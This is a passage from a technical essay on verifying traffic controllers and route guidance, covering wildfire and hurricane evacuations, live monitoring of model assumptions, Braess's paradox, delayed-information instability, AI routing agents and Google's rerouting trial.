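| 11:15 | Eastbound traffic on Sunset slows all the way to Temescal Canyon Road | INRIX |
| 11:30 | A side road has a line of cars almost a mile long waiting to reach Sunset | LAPD |
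| 11:45 | Speeds on eastbound Sunset fall to 8 mph | INRIX |
| 12:07 | First evacuation order | LAFD |
| 1:05 pm | With fire on both sides of Palisades Drive, police tell drivers to leave their cars and walk | LAPD |
| 1:15 pm | Abandoned cars catch fire | LAPD |
| 3:15 pm | Traffic on western Sunset stops entirely, according to the university | University of Maryland |

The last entry is two hours after drivers near the same junction left their cars. INRIX instead describes 3:15 as the time when data from that part of Sunset stopped because speeds were too low. Most likely, traffic had stopped long before and the data then ran out.

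Firefighters later used a bulldozer to push the abandoned cars off the road. Conservation of vehicles still held, but the cars had become an obstruction. A model that assumes every car has a driver would still have represented them as a queue about to move.

Nearly all the residents escaped, some of them on foot, so a jammed road does not always mean a failed evacuation. A specification about queues would not capture whether people escaped, which mattered most that day.

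### Houston and Lahaina

In September 2005 more than two million people left the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. More Texans died in the evacuation than in the storm. Many of the evacuees lived outside the zones that officials had told to evacuate. Traffic crawled for most of a day, cars ran out of fuel, and officials opened the inbound lanes of Interstate 45 to outbound traffic only after the road had jammed.

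The unexpected demand also reduced the capacity of the roads. Cars that run out of fuel block lanes, which makes every trip longer and causes more cars to run out. An engineer who tests a plan by varying demand and capacity separately would miss this feedback.

The August 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, killed 102 people, and flames reached cars stuck in traffic. Lu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling for Wildfire Evacuation*, simulated the evacuation with the kinematic wave model and found that the number of exit lanes determined its speed. Reversing one southbound lane of the highway, to make three northbound lanes, gave nearly all the possible improvement. A fourth northbound lane did not help residents further and could be left to emergency vehicles.

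Suppose each exit lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour and the town's streets can deliver 3,000. A third lane then raises the outflow from 2,000 to 3,000, but a fourth adds nothing because the streets can't deliver any more vehicles. Lu and colleagues derived a formula for this threshold. They also found that better route choices helped while the roads still had room but did little once the roads had jammed.

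The model makes an optimistic assumption about drivers. At each junction, they divide among the roads ahead according to fixed preferences, as long as each road has room for its share. If one doesn't, the model instead divides the traffic in proportion to the room on each road.

Suppose 2,000 cars an hour reach a junction with two exits that can each take 1,000, and 80 percent of the drivers prefer the first exit. Under the stricter rule in Coogan and colleagues' model, drivers waiting for the first exit block the others, and only 1,250 cars an hour get through. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, all 2,000 get through. Police directing traffic might achieve something like that, but the rule would have poorly described Pacific Palisades, where the share of drivers heading for Sunset rose while the road was jammed. Lu and colleagues' rule is useful for finding out what good traffic management could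 achieve, but a safety proof needs the stricter rule.

### Inputs or driving behaviour

These cases suggest that traffic models fail in evacuations mainly because their inputs are wrong, and much less because people drive differently. A rough comparison supports this. Suppose planners expect 8,000 cars to leave by a road whose two outbound lanes together carry 4,000 an hour. The table changes one assumption at a time, by amounts taken from the fires and hurricanes.

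| What changes | Time to clear the road |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 h 00 min |
| Capacity 2 percent lower | 2 h 02 min |
| Capacity 5 percent lower | 2 h 06 min |
| Capacity 16 percent lower | 2 h 23 min |
| 59 percent more cars | 3 h 11 min |
| Share of cars choosing this road is 43 percent instead of 26 | 3 h 18 min |
| One of the two lanes blocked | 4 h 00 min |

The Palisades figures cover a single hour, so they indicate only the scale of such errors. But the largest measured change in driving adds 23 minutes, while each input error adds more than an hour. For Lahaina, Lu and colleagues also expect capacity limits to matter more than changes in how people drive.

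This comparison is not entirely fair, because the small changes in driving were found on wide roads some distance from the flames, and the large changes in inputs on streets next to the fire. California's database of traffic measurements covers only freeways, and Rohaert and colleagues acknowledge that the important traffic in a fire is often on smaller roads. Nobody has a measured flow-density curve for Palisades Drive that morning. GPS records from cars could fill part of the gap, but they cover only some vehicles, and the records for western Sunset ended where they were needed.

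The claim is wrong for crashes. After the crash on the test road, demand and routes are as the model assumed. The blocked lane cuts capacity from 6,000 to 4,000 vehicles an hour, and the way people drive past the crash cuts it further to 2,940, or to 2,160 using the Dutch average. Driving behaviour causes almost half of the total loss in the Dutch case.

A verifier should therefore allow for large errors in estimates of demand, routes and which roads are open during an evacuation. There is no good evidence yet that people still drive normally near the fire.

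### What a monitor could notice

For traffic, the monitoring that Dalrymple and colleagues propose means checking each assumption in the proof against live data.

| Assumption in the proof | What to watch | What happened in Pacific Palisades |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow stays below a maximum | Cars entering the road | 59 percent more cars leaving between noon and one |
| Drivers turn in known shares | Share of cars taking each exit | 43 percent heading for Sunset instead of 26 |
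| Outflow stays above a minimum | Counts or speeds past the bottleneck | 8 mph on eastbound Sunset by 11:45 |
| The road is open | Cameras, reports, and whether data still arrive | No data from western Sunset after 3:15 |

A crash on the test road shows how quickly such a monitor can react. A detector just downstream counts an average of 75 vehicles a minute before the crash and 49 after it. If cars arrive at random, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a three-minute count is 183 or lower would catch nearly every such crash, but it would also give more than one false alarm a day. With five-minute counts and a threshold of 305, false alarms would fall to about one every three weeks.

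Five minutes is a large part of the 19 minutes the queue takes to reach the exit. Speeds upstream of the crash would give an earlier sign, and the learned controller on Interstate 24 took less than a minute on average.

In Pacific Palisades, speed data showed trouble on Sunset Boulevard about 50 minutes before the first evacuation order, a real success for this kind of monitoring. Later, the same data were missing for the most dangerous stretch of road. A monitor that took this to mean nothing was wrong would have missed the worst of the trouble, so monitors should raise an alarm when data are missing.

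A monitor can't detect people who are still packing their cars. By the time it counts them, the road may already be full. It also can't distinguish a crash from a fire or a football match from low speeds alone, and the right response depends on the cause.

### A fallback for each emergency

After an ordinary crash, a reasonable fallback is to keep cars away from the queue, for instance by closing upstream ramps or diverting drivers at the exit. The table gives the share of the test road's traffic that must leave at the exit to keep the queue from growing past it within 30 minutes.

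| Outflow past the crash (veh/h) | If diversion starts after 5 minutes | If diversion starts after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,940 | 15% | 18% |
| 2,160 | 29% | 37% |
| 0 | 70% | 87% |

Persuading 15 percent of drivers to leave seems feasible with good signs, but getting 70 percent to leave would probably require the police to close the road. The fallback therefore needs separate evidence about how drivers respond, and the streets beyond the exit need room for the extra cars.

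Ramp meters and perimeter signals keep queues short on an ordinary afternoon by holding cars back, but in a fire this could be deadly because it would keep evacuees close to the flames. The specification has to change from keeping queues short to getting people out, and someone outside the traffic system, such as the fire service, has to tell the controller when the change is needed. Navigation apps also need to be told about fires, since they have sent drivers towards them because the roads there looked empty.

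Some familiar fallbacks are also designed for a different danger. When a conflict monitor switches the signals at a busy junction to flashing, fewer cars get through than when the signals are working. A robotaxi that stops to ask for help protects its passengers but may block everyone behind it.

An evacuation fallback also has to work without power, phones or a link to the traffic centre. In Pacific Palisades, mobile networks failed or were overloaded, and at 4:20 p.m. police learned that the utility had shut down a radio relay. Officers at the main junctions on Sunset Boulevard could not keep traffic moving, partly because no one had set aside routes for leaving.

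The Lahaina study suggests that an evacuation plan should specify which lanes to reverse, which one to keep for fire engines and which exits to hold open. Planners can test such a plan in a traffic model long before a fire, using pessimistic assumptions about demand and routes. People still have to carry it out by stopping the oncoming traffic and blocking every entrance to a reversed lane. In Pacific Palisades, they would have had about an hour to do this between the first reports of fire and the standstill on Sunset.

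## Route guidance that changes the traffic it predicts

The proofs about traffic controllers take the inflow as given. On the test road it is 4,500 vehicles an hour, whatever happens at the lane closure. But many drivers use a navigation app that shows the queue within minutes. If one driver in nine then takes another route, the remaining 4,000 an hour fit through the two open lanes and the queue stops growing. Apps can also make the queue worse. If a crash blocks a parallel road and apps send 200 extra vehicles an hour to the test road, the inflow exceeds 4,680 an hour, the highest rate at which the queue stays short of the exit for half an hour.

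The inflow therefore depends on the advice, and the advice depends on the traffic that the inflow produces. Unlike an evacuation, which rarely happens and changes demand from outside the traffic system, route guidance changes demand from inside the system every day.

### Equilibrium and the best possible split

Wardrop described in 1952 where this loop might settle. In a user equilibrium, no driver can shorten their trip by switching routes while everyone else keeps to theirs, so all the routes in use for that trip take equally long. The system optimum is the split of traffic that gives the lowest total travel time. The two can differ because a driver who joins a busy road considers their own travel time but not the delay they cause the drivers behind them.

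The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every trip longer. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses a small network of this kind, scaled here to 4,000 drivers. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge, which takes n/100 minutes when n cars use it, and then follows a wide road that always takes 30 minutes. The southern route starts with another wide road and ends with another narrow bridge. Half the drivers take each route, so every trip takes 20 + 30 = 50 minutes.

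The city then connects the two bridges with a short link that takes no time to drive. The first driver to use both bridges needs only 40 minutes, so others take the same route until it no longer saves time.

| | Before the link | After the link |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the northern route | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cars on the southern route | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cars using both bridges | – | 2,000 |
| Cars on each bridge | 2,000 | 3,000 |
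| Travel time on every route | 50 min | 60 min |

No single driver can now save time by changing route. The system optimum is still 50 minutes, with nobody on the link, but any driver could then save 10 minutes by using it.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time at the user equilibrium is at most a third longer than at the optimum. Bittihn and Schadschneider suggest in *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (2020) that the paradox may exist only in equilibria that real drivers never reach.

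### Learning about a road can slow you down

Navigation apps tell drivers about roads they didn't know. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) asked whether this information can hurt the drivers who receive it. In their model, each group of drivers knows some of the roads and settles into an equilibrium among the routes it knows. The paradox occurs if one group learns of more roads and its own trips then take longer.

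Their example has five roads, again scaled here to minutes and cars. Roads A and B lead from home to a junction, roads C and D lead from the junction to work, and a bypass avoids the junction. With n thousand cars on a road, A takes 10n minutes, B takes 15 + 20n, C takes 26.7n, D always takes 40 and the bypass takes 20n. At first, 3,250 app users know B, C and the bypass, while 1,000 other drivers know A, D and the bypass. Then the app adds road A to the roads its users know.

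| Route | Cars before | Minutes before | Cars after | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then D (other drivers) | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| B then C (app users) | 750 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
| A then C (app users, once they know A) | – | – | 1,500 | 55 |
| Bypass (both groups) | 2,500 | 50 | 2,750 | 55 |

At first, taking A and then C would have saved an app user 20 minutes. But as app users crowd onto A, the other drivers switch to the bypass, which most app users were already taking. Everyone, including the app users, ends up five minutes slower.

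Acemoglu and colleagues prove which road networks can never produce this paradox. The network must consist of one or more parts joined end to end, and within each part every route must include a stretch of road that no other route uses. Two parallel roads qualify. In any other network, some travel-time functions produce the paradox. A computer can check a map for this property in time proportional to the map's size, without any data on drivers. Few real networks would pass the check, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that route guidance may make traffic problems worse.

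That conclusion is limited, because failing the check means only that the paradox occurs for some travel times, which may be nothing like the real ones. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) also shows that under another simple definition of performance, no network has the paradox. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that unequal information doesn't worsen the worst-case inefficiency of an ordinary user equilibrium.

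### Following yesterday's report

These results compare one equilibrium with another and assume that traffic reaches equilibrium. Outdated information can prevent this. Suppose N commuters choose between two identical roads, and a road with n commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If they split evenly, each trip takes 60 minutes. Suppose also that a service reports each morning which road was emptier the day before. If everyone takes that road, each trip takes 100 minutes. The next morning the service reports that the other road was emptier, and everyone switches to it.

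If only some drivers follow the report and the rest split evenly, the followers do worse than the drivers who ignore it.

| Share who follow the report | Followers (min) | Drivers who ignore it, on average (min) | Everyone, on average (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 70 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 100% | 100 | – | 100 |

Real drivers respond more to a large difference in travel time than to a small one, which can limit the swings. With a 55:45 split, the roads take 64 and 56 minutes. Suppose each minute of difference moves the next day's split half a percentage point from even, in favor of the faster road. The 8-minute difference then produces a split of 46:54, and the imbalance keeps shrinking. If each minute moves the split a whole percentage point, the next splits are 42:58 and about 63:37, and the imbalance grows. The swings shrink below 0.625 points per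 minute and grow above it. Stability therefore depends on how strongly drivers respond to outdated information, as it does in a line of cars.

### How much delay two roads can tolerate

Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, studied a continuous version of this problem. Cars arrive all the time and choose between two equal roads, each of which slows down as it fills. Drivers choose by a logit rule, a standard model in which the share who take road 1 is

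$$\frac{e^{-\beta t_1}}{e^{-\beta t_1} + e^{-\beta t_2}}.$$

Here t₁ and t₂ are the reported travel times, and β sets how strongly drivers respond to a difference between them. The reports describe the roads as they were a time τ earlier. This delay includes the time needed to collect the data and the time the driver takes to reach the road in question, so faster sensors can remove only part of it.

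A small imbalance between the roads swings back and forth and dies out if the delay is below a critical value. With a longer delay, the swings grow until one road jams. Nearly all drivers then choose the other road, which jams too, even though the two roads together could have carried all the traffic.

The table gives the critical delay that follows from their equations if each road takes 10 minutes to drive when empty and traffic arrives at 85 percent of the two roads' combined capacity.

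| Share who choose the faster-looking road when reports differ by 10 minutes | Critical delay |
|---|---|
| 62% | None: small swings die out at any delay |
| 73% | 55 min |
| 88% | 19 min |
| 95% | 12 min |

A delay of a few minutes is harmless in all four rows. But an app that gives its users only the fastest route pushes traffic towards the conditions in the last row and beyond. To certify such a service, an engineer would need measured upper limits on both the drivers' response and the delay.

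Krall and colleagues found two remedies. One is to report an average over a longer period, which makes drivers react less to brief peaks. This helps when the data are old but makes things worse when they are nearly current, because averaging adds its own delay. The other is to give the information to fewer drivers. Simulations of individual cars on a grid of streets supported the findings, although on that grid up-to-date information did improve traffic.

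A simulation closer to the test road also produced swings. In *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), a stalled car blocks one lane of a two-lane freeway, and drivers can take a slower bypass. Whenever congestion pushed drivers onto the bypass and they chose by reported travel time, traffic oscillated and travel times on the two routes did not appear to converge. Each cycle took about 1,000 seconds, mostly to clear the congestion near the stalled car. The test road's half hour would contain fewer than two such cycles, so a proof about where traffic eventually settles would be of little use for predicting traffic in that time.

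### A theorem that guarantees stability

Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, prove that certain messages to drivers keep traffic stable. Their model has one origin, one destination, any number of separate parallel routes and a constant inflow λ. Drivers gradually adjust towards a logit choice with response η. The service reports a time u_j for each route j, which depends on the density x_j there. The two main conditions are

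$$\lambda \le C_j\, e^{\eta u_j^{\min}} \sum_i e^{-\eta u_i^{\max}} \ \text{ for every route } j, \qquad \left|\frac{du_j}{dx_j}\right| < \frac{2\mu}{\lambda\eta}.$$

C_j is the route's capacity, the minimum and maximum are taken over the times reported while traffic flows freely, and μ is the lowest rate at which any route's outflow rises with density in free traffic. The first condition ensures that no possible message attracts more drivers to a route than it can carry. The second limits how sharply the reported time can change when a few more cars arrive.

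If both hold, there is exactly one equilibrium with free-flowing traffic. Traffic that starts out flowing freely, with no route receiving more traffic than its capacity, settles into that equilibrium without ever becoming congested.

For two identical roads, the first condition becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2C} \le e^{-\eta R},$$

where R is the difference between the times reported for a full road and an empty one. Take drivers of whom 73 percent choose the faster-looking road when reports differ by 10 minutes, so η is 0.1 per minute. If traffic arrives at 75 percent of the joint capacity, R may be at most 2.9 minutes. At 95 percent, it may be only half a minute. The guarantee is strictest about the reports when the roads are busiest, which is when drivers most want to know the difference.

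In the paper's numerical example, drivers choose among five routes and are told the true travel times. If they respond strongly enough, the fastest route becomes congested. A designed message prevents this. One version, whose design also penalises departures from the truth, reports a time of 6 for the fastest route, which takes 2 when empty and about 3.8 at the equilibrium. Drivers would presumably notice, and Garjani and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop acting on information that doesn't match their trips. That would change the response η, on which the proof depends.

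The theorem also leaves out delayed information, changing inflow and routes that share a road. It applies only while traffic flows freely, so it doesn't cover the test road after the lane closes.

### AI agents and people on the same two roads

The logit rule treats drivers as varied, since it always predicts that some will take the road that looks slower. AI assistants that choose routes for many people may vary less. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, using the two-road game in which a trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. The 50 agents were separate calls to the same GPT model. Each was given the rules, its own last five trips and the same morning message as the others. The last message in the table also warned that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, which might congest the emptier road.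 People played two of the versions in groups of 20 and earned more for shorter trips.

| Morning message | AI agents (min) | People (min) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | – |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 62.0 |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 | – |
| The tip plus the warning | 95 | 61.8 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, as in the worst case above. With the warning, about 96 percent stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. At a 47:3 split, an agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but few tried. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

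People stayed close to an even split under both messages because those who consistently followed the tip roughly offset those who consistently avoided it. The agents' habits were much more alike than people's.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added about 3 minutes for a Claude model and about 5 for a Gemini model. With reasoning switched on, the original GPT model averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But instances of a newer GPT model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at the default setting even without the warning, so an operator couldn't assume that a model update would leave traffic unchanged.

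Mixed groups received the tip and the warning, and here the people adapted.

| AI agents among 20 players | People (min) | AI agents (min) | Everyone (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

With ten agents, the overall average travel time looks almost ideal, but people who let an agent choose their route would spend nine minutes a day longer traveling than those who chose for themselves. A specification for total travel time would not capture this difference.

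The game is far simpler than a city, and every agent had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the avoidance. Ezaki and colleagues also used the standard logit model to simulate drivers who learned from the reported times. These simulated drivers swung between the roads, with about 94 percent on one road on a typical day. Real people given the same reports did not, which is the most awkward result for anyone trying to verify the model. The comparison depends on the response strength chosen for the simulation, but it suggests that a model can predict worse outcomes than people produce and better outcomes than software produces.

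### Leonia and the simulated cities

In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent so many drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) describes the case and then tests in simulation whether such concentration is typical. Each app user may well have saved time, since the diversion harmed people who weren't making the trip. Under a specification that covers only the highway, the diversion would count as a success.

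In one study, simulated cars followed routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox through SUMO models of Milan, Rome and Florence. When every driver used the same service, the number of different street segments in use fell by 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 10 to 14 percent in Rome and 4 to 7 percent in Milan. The services tend to give everyone making the same trip the same route.

In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions at first fell as more drivers used a navigation service. In Florence, they fell by about 27 percent when 70 to 80 percent of drivers used one, but the reduction shrank as use increased further. In Rome, the largest reduction was about 3 percent on average, and with some services emissions eventually rose above the level without any app, by up to 9 percent. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, a later version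 of the study, found the same patterns in simplified settings.

These simulations probably exaggerate the concentration. The routes came from the services' historical data, so the services could not react to the jams that their advice caused in the simulation. Real apps do react, and *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) describes the result as congestion spreading through the network. Both findings can be right, because identical advice concentrates traffic until the preferred road slows down, and live updates then send the excess traffic into places like Leonia.

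How widely traffic can spread depends on the road network. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) scores trips in 56 cities by how many routes come within 30 percent of the fastest and how little those routes overlap. On a scale of 0 to 10, city medians ranged from 5.3 in Mumbai to 8.7 in Tokyo. About 12.5 percent of trips with scores near 0 were severely congested, compared with 2.2 percent of those near 10. Scores are lower near motorways and ring roads, so drivers there have fewer good alternatives if a lane closes.

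### Google's ten-city experiment

The best field evidence comes from Google's test of whether its own app could relieve congestion. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *Nature Cities*. In each of ten large US cities, the team picked about 100 regularly congested road segments. On treatment days, Google Maps penalised those segments in its route calculations and sent drivers around them if another route took a similar time. For six months, treatment days alternated with days of normal routing. The trial changed the recommended route for under 2 percent of observed trips.

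| | Typical change in speed |
|---|---|
| The targeted segments | about +2% |
| All segments that gained or lost traffic | about +0.35% |
| The same segments in the morning and afternoon peaks | +0.5% |

Fuel consumption rates on the targeted segments fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Each driver gains very little, since 0.35 percent of a half-hour drive is about six seconds, but Google estimates that each city could save thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per year.

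Switching the rerouting on and off for the whole city avoids a problem with testing it on randomly chosen drivers. The other drivers would have shared the emptier roads, so comparing the two groups would have hidden much of the effect. The second row of the table also includes the roads that received the extra cars, so the gain isn't just congestion moved onto them.

But Google designed the trial, ran it on its own app, chose the cities and segments, and published the results. Nobody else could repeat it without the company's cooperation. Alternating days also give drivers little chance to change their habits, and the headline figures are medians, which a very bad afternoon on one small street would hardly affect.

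It may have worked partly because only a small share of trips was altered. In the two-road game, the average delay grows with the square of the share of drivers who follow the report. The delay is about one second per trip if 2 percent follow it and ten minutes if half do. A trial at 2 percent could therefore look harmless and provide no evidence about the instability that appears at higher shares.

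### Empty roads in the Skirball Fire

In December 2017, the Skirball Fire closed Interstate 405 in Los Angeles. Police warned drivers not to rely on navigation apps, because the apps had led some people trying to get around the fire into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. According to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone, so its empty streets may have looked like fast routes. Road closures reached Waze only after several rounds of checks that started with officers in the field.

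An evacuated street and a quiet one appear at the same point on a fundamental diagram, with low density and high speed. The apps may have predicted the travel times correctly, and a more accurate traffic model would not have helped. They lacked a rule for excluding the area from their routes and someone to trigger it quickly.

### Several apps at once

Drivers use several competing apps, and each app's best advice depends on what the others recommend. In Wang and Anastasopoulos's model, each app has a fixed group of users and minimises that group's total travel time. Users follow a recommendation unless they expect another route to save them more than a certain amount.

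On the network with the two bridges, the best possible average travel time is 50 minutes, and the average at user equilibrium is 60. If users tolerate a detour of only 2 minutes, the average is about 57 minutes regardless of the number of apps, but if they tolerate 10, the average depends on how many apps there are.

| Equal-sized apps | Average travel time (min) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 |
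| 4 | 52.8 |
| 8 | 55.6 |
| Very many | 60.0 |

An app used by half the drivers accounts for half the delay that its advice causes, while an app used by an eighth of them accounts for only an eighth, so its advice comes close to what selfish drivers would do anyway. The figures apply only to this network, and Wang and Anastasopoulos do not claim that more apps are always worse.

They also assume that users never change apps. In the best case, every driver could save 10 minutes by crossing both bridges, and a rival app that showed drivers this route would attract users. Competition for users therefore probably pushes apps towards the user equilibrium, even if each company would prefer to spread traffic out. Google's experiment required much smaller sacrifices from drivers because it used only alternatives with similar travel times.

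A proof that certifies one route guidance app has to treat competing apps as part of the environment and allow for any advice they might give. Otherwise, all the apps have to accept limits in advance, as when two districts guarantee each other a maximum flow across a bridge.

### What a certificate could cover

One option is to certify a fixed point, a split of traffic that stays the same after drivers respond to reports of it. This requires a stated level of compliance, a limit on the delay and a roughly constant inflow. The theorem by Garjani and colleagues is the best available version. It suits parallel motorways on an ordinary day, but on the test road the inflow, the outflow and the advice would all change during the half hour that matters.

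A cap on diverted flow requires much less. An app can count the drivers it has sent down a street and stop at a set number, so a program can check the rule without a model of drivers, as with the output rules on Interstate 24. The app can't count drivers who divert on their own, and if there are several apps, each needs its own share of the cap.

Suppose the test road's outflow drops by 10 percent to 3,600 vehicles an hour, and advice swings as in the freeway simulation. For 500 seconds nobody leaves at the exit, and for the next 500 seconds drivers leave at a rate of 1,800 an hour. The motorway queue never exceeds about 0.9 km. But if the street at the end of the exit ramp can take only 900 cars an hour, each burst leaves 125 cars waiting, which fill at least a kilometre of lane. Most ramps are shorter than that, so the cars would back up onto the motorway at the place the specification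 protects. If the exit flow is capped at 900 an hour, the street can take every car that leaves, and the motorway queue stays under 2 km for the half hour even if the advice works only half the time.

The cap limits how many drivers leave, but it can't ensure that enough do. At this outflow, at least 80 vehicles an hour have to leave to keep the exit clear. If between 10 and 50 percent of drivers follow the advice, an app that advises 800 an hour will divert between 80 and 400, and the street has room for them. After a crash that leaves an outflow of 2,940, about 675 an hour would have to leave within five minutes. At 10 percent compliance, advising every driver on the road would divert only 450 an hour, so no message could guarantee that enough drivers leave.

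Where neither proof is possible, the operator can run a staged trial, starting with a small share of trips, alternating days as Google did, and raising the share only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage needs its own evidence, because problems can grow faster than the share. Six months of alternating days give about 90 treatment days. If none breaks the specification, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3.3 percent of such days would. This result is far short of a proof, and it holds only until a rival app changes its advice or a new model starts choosing the routes.
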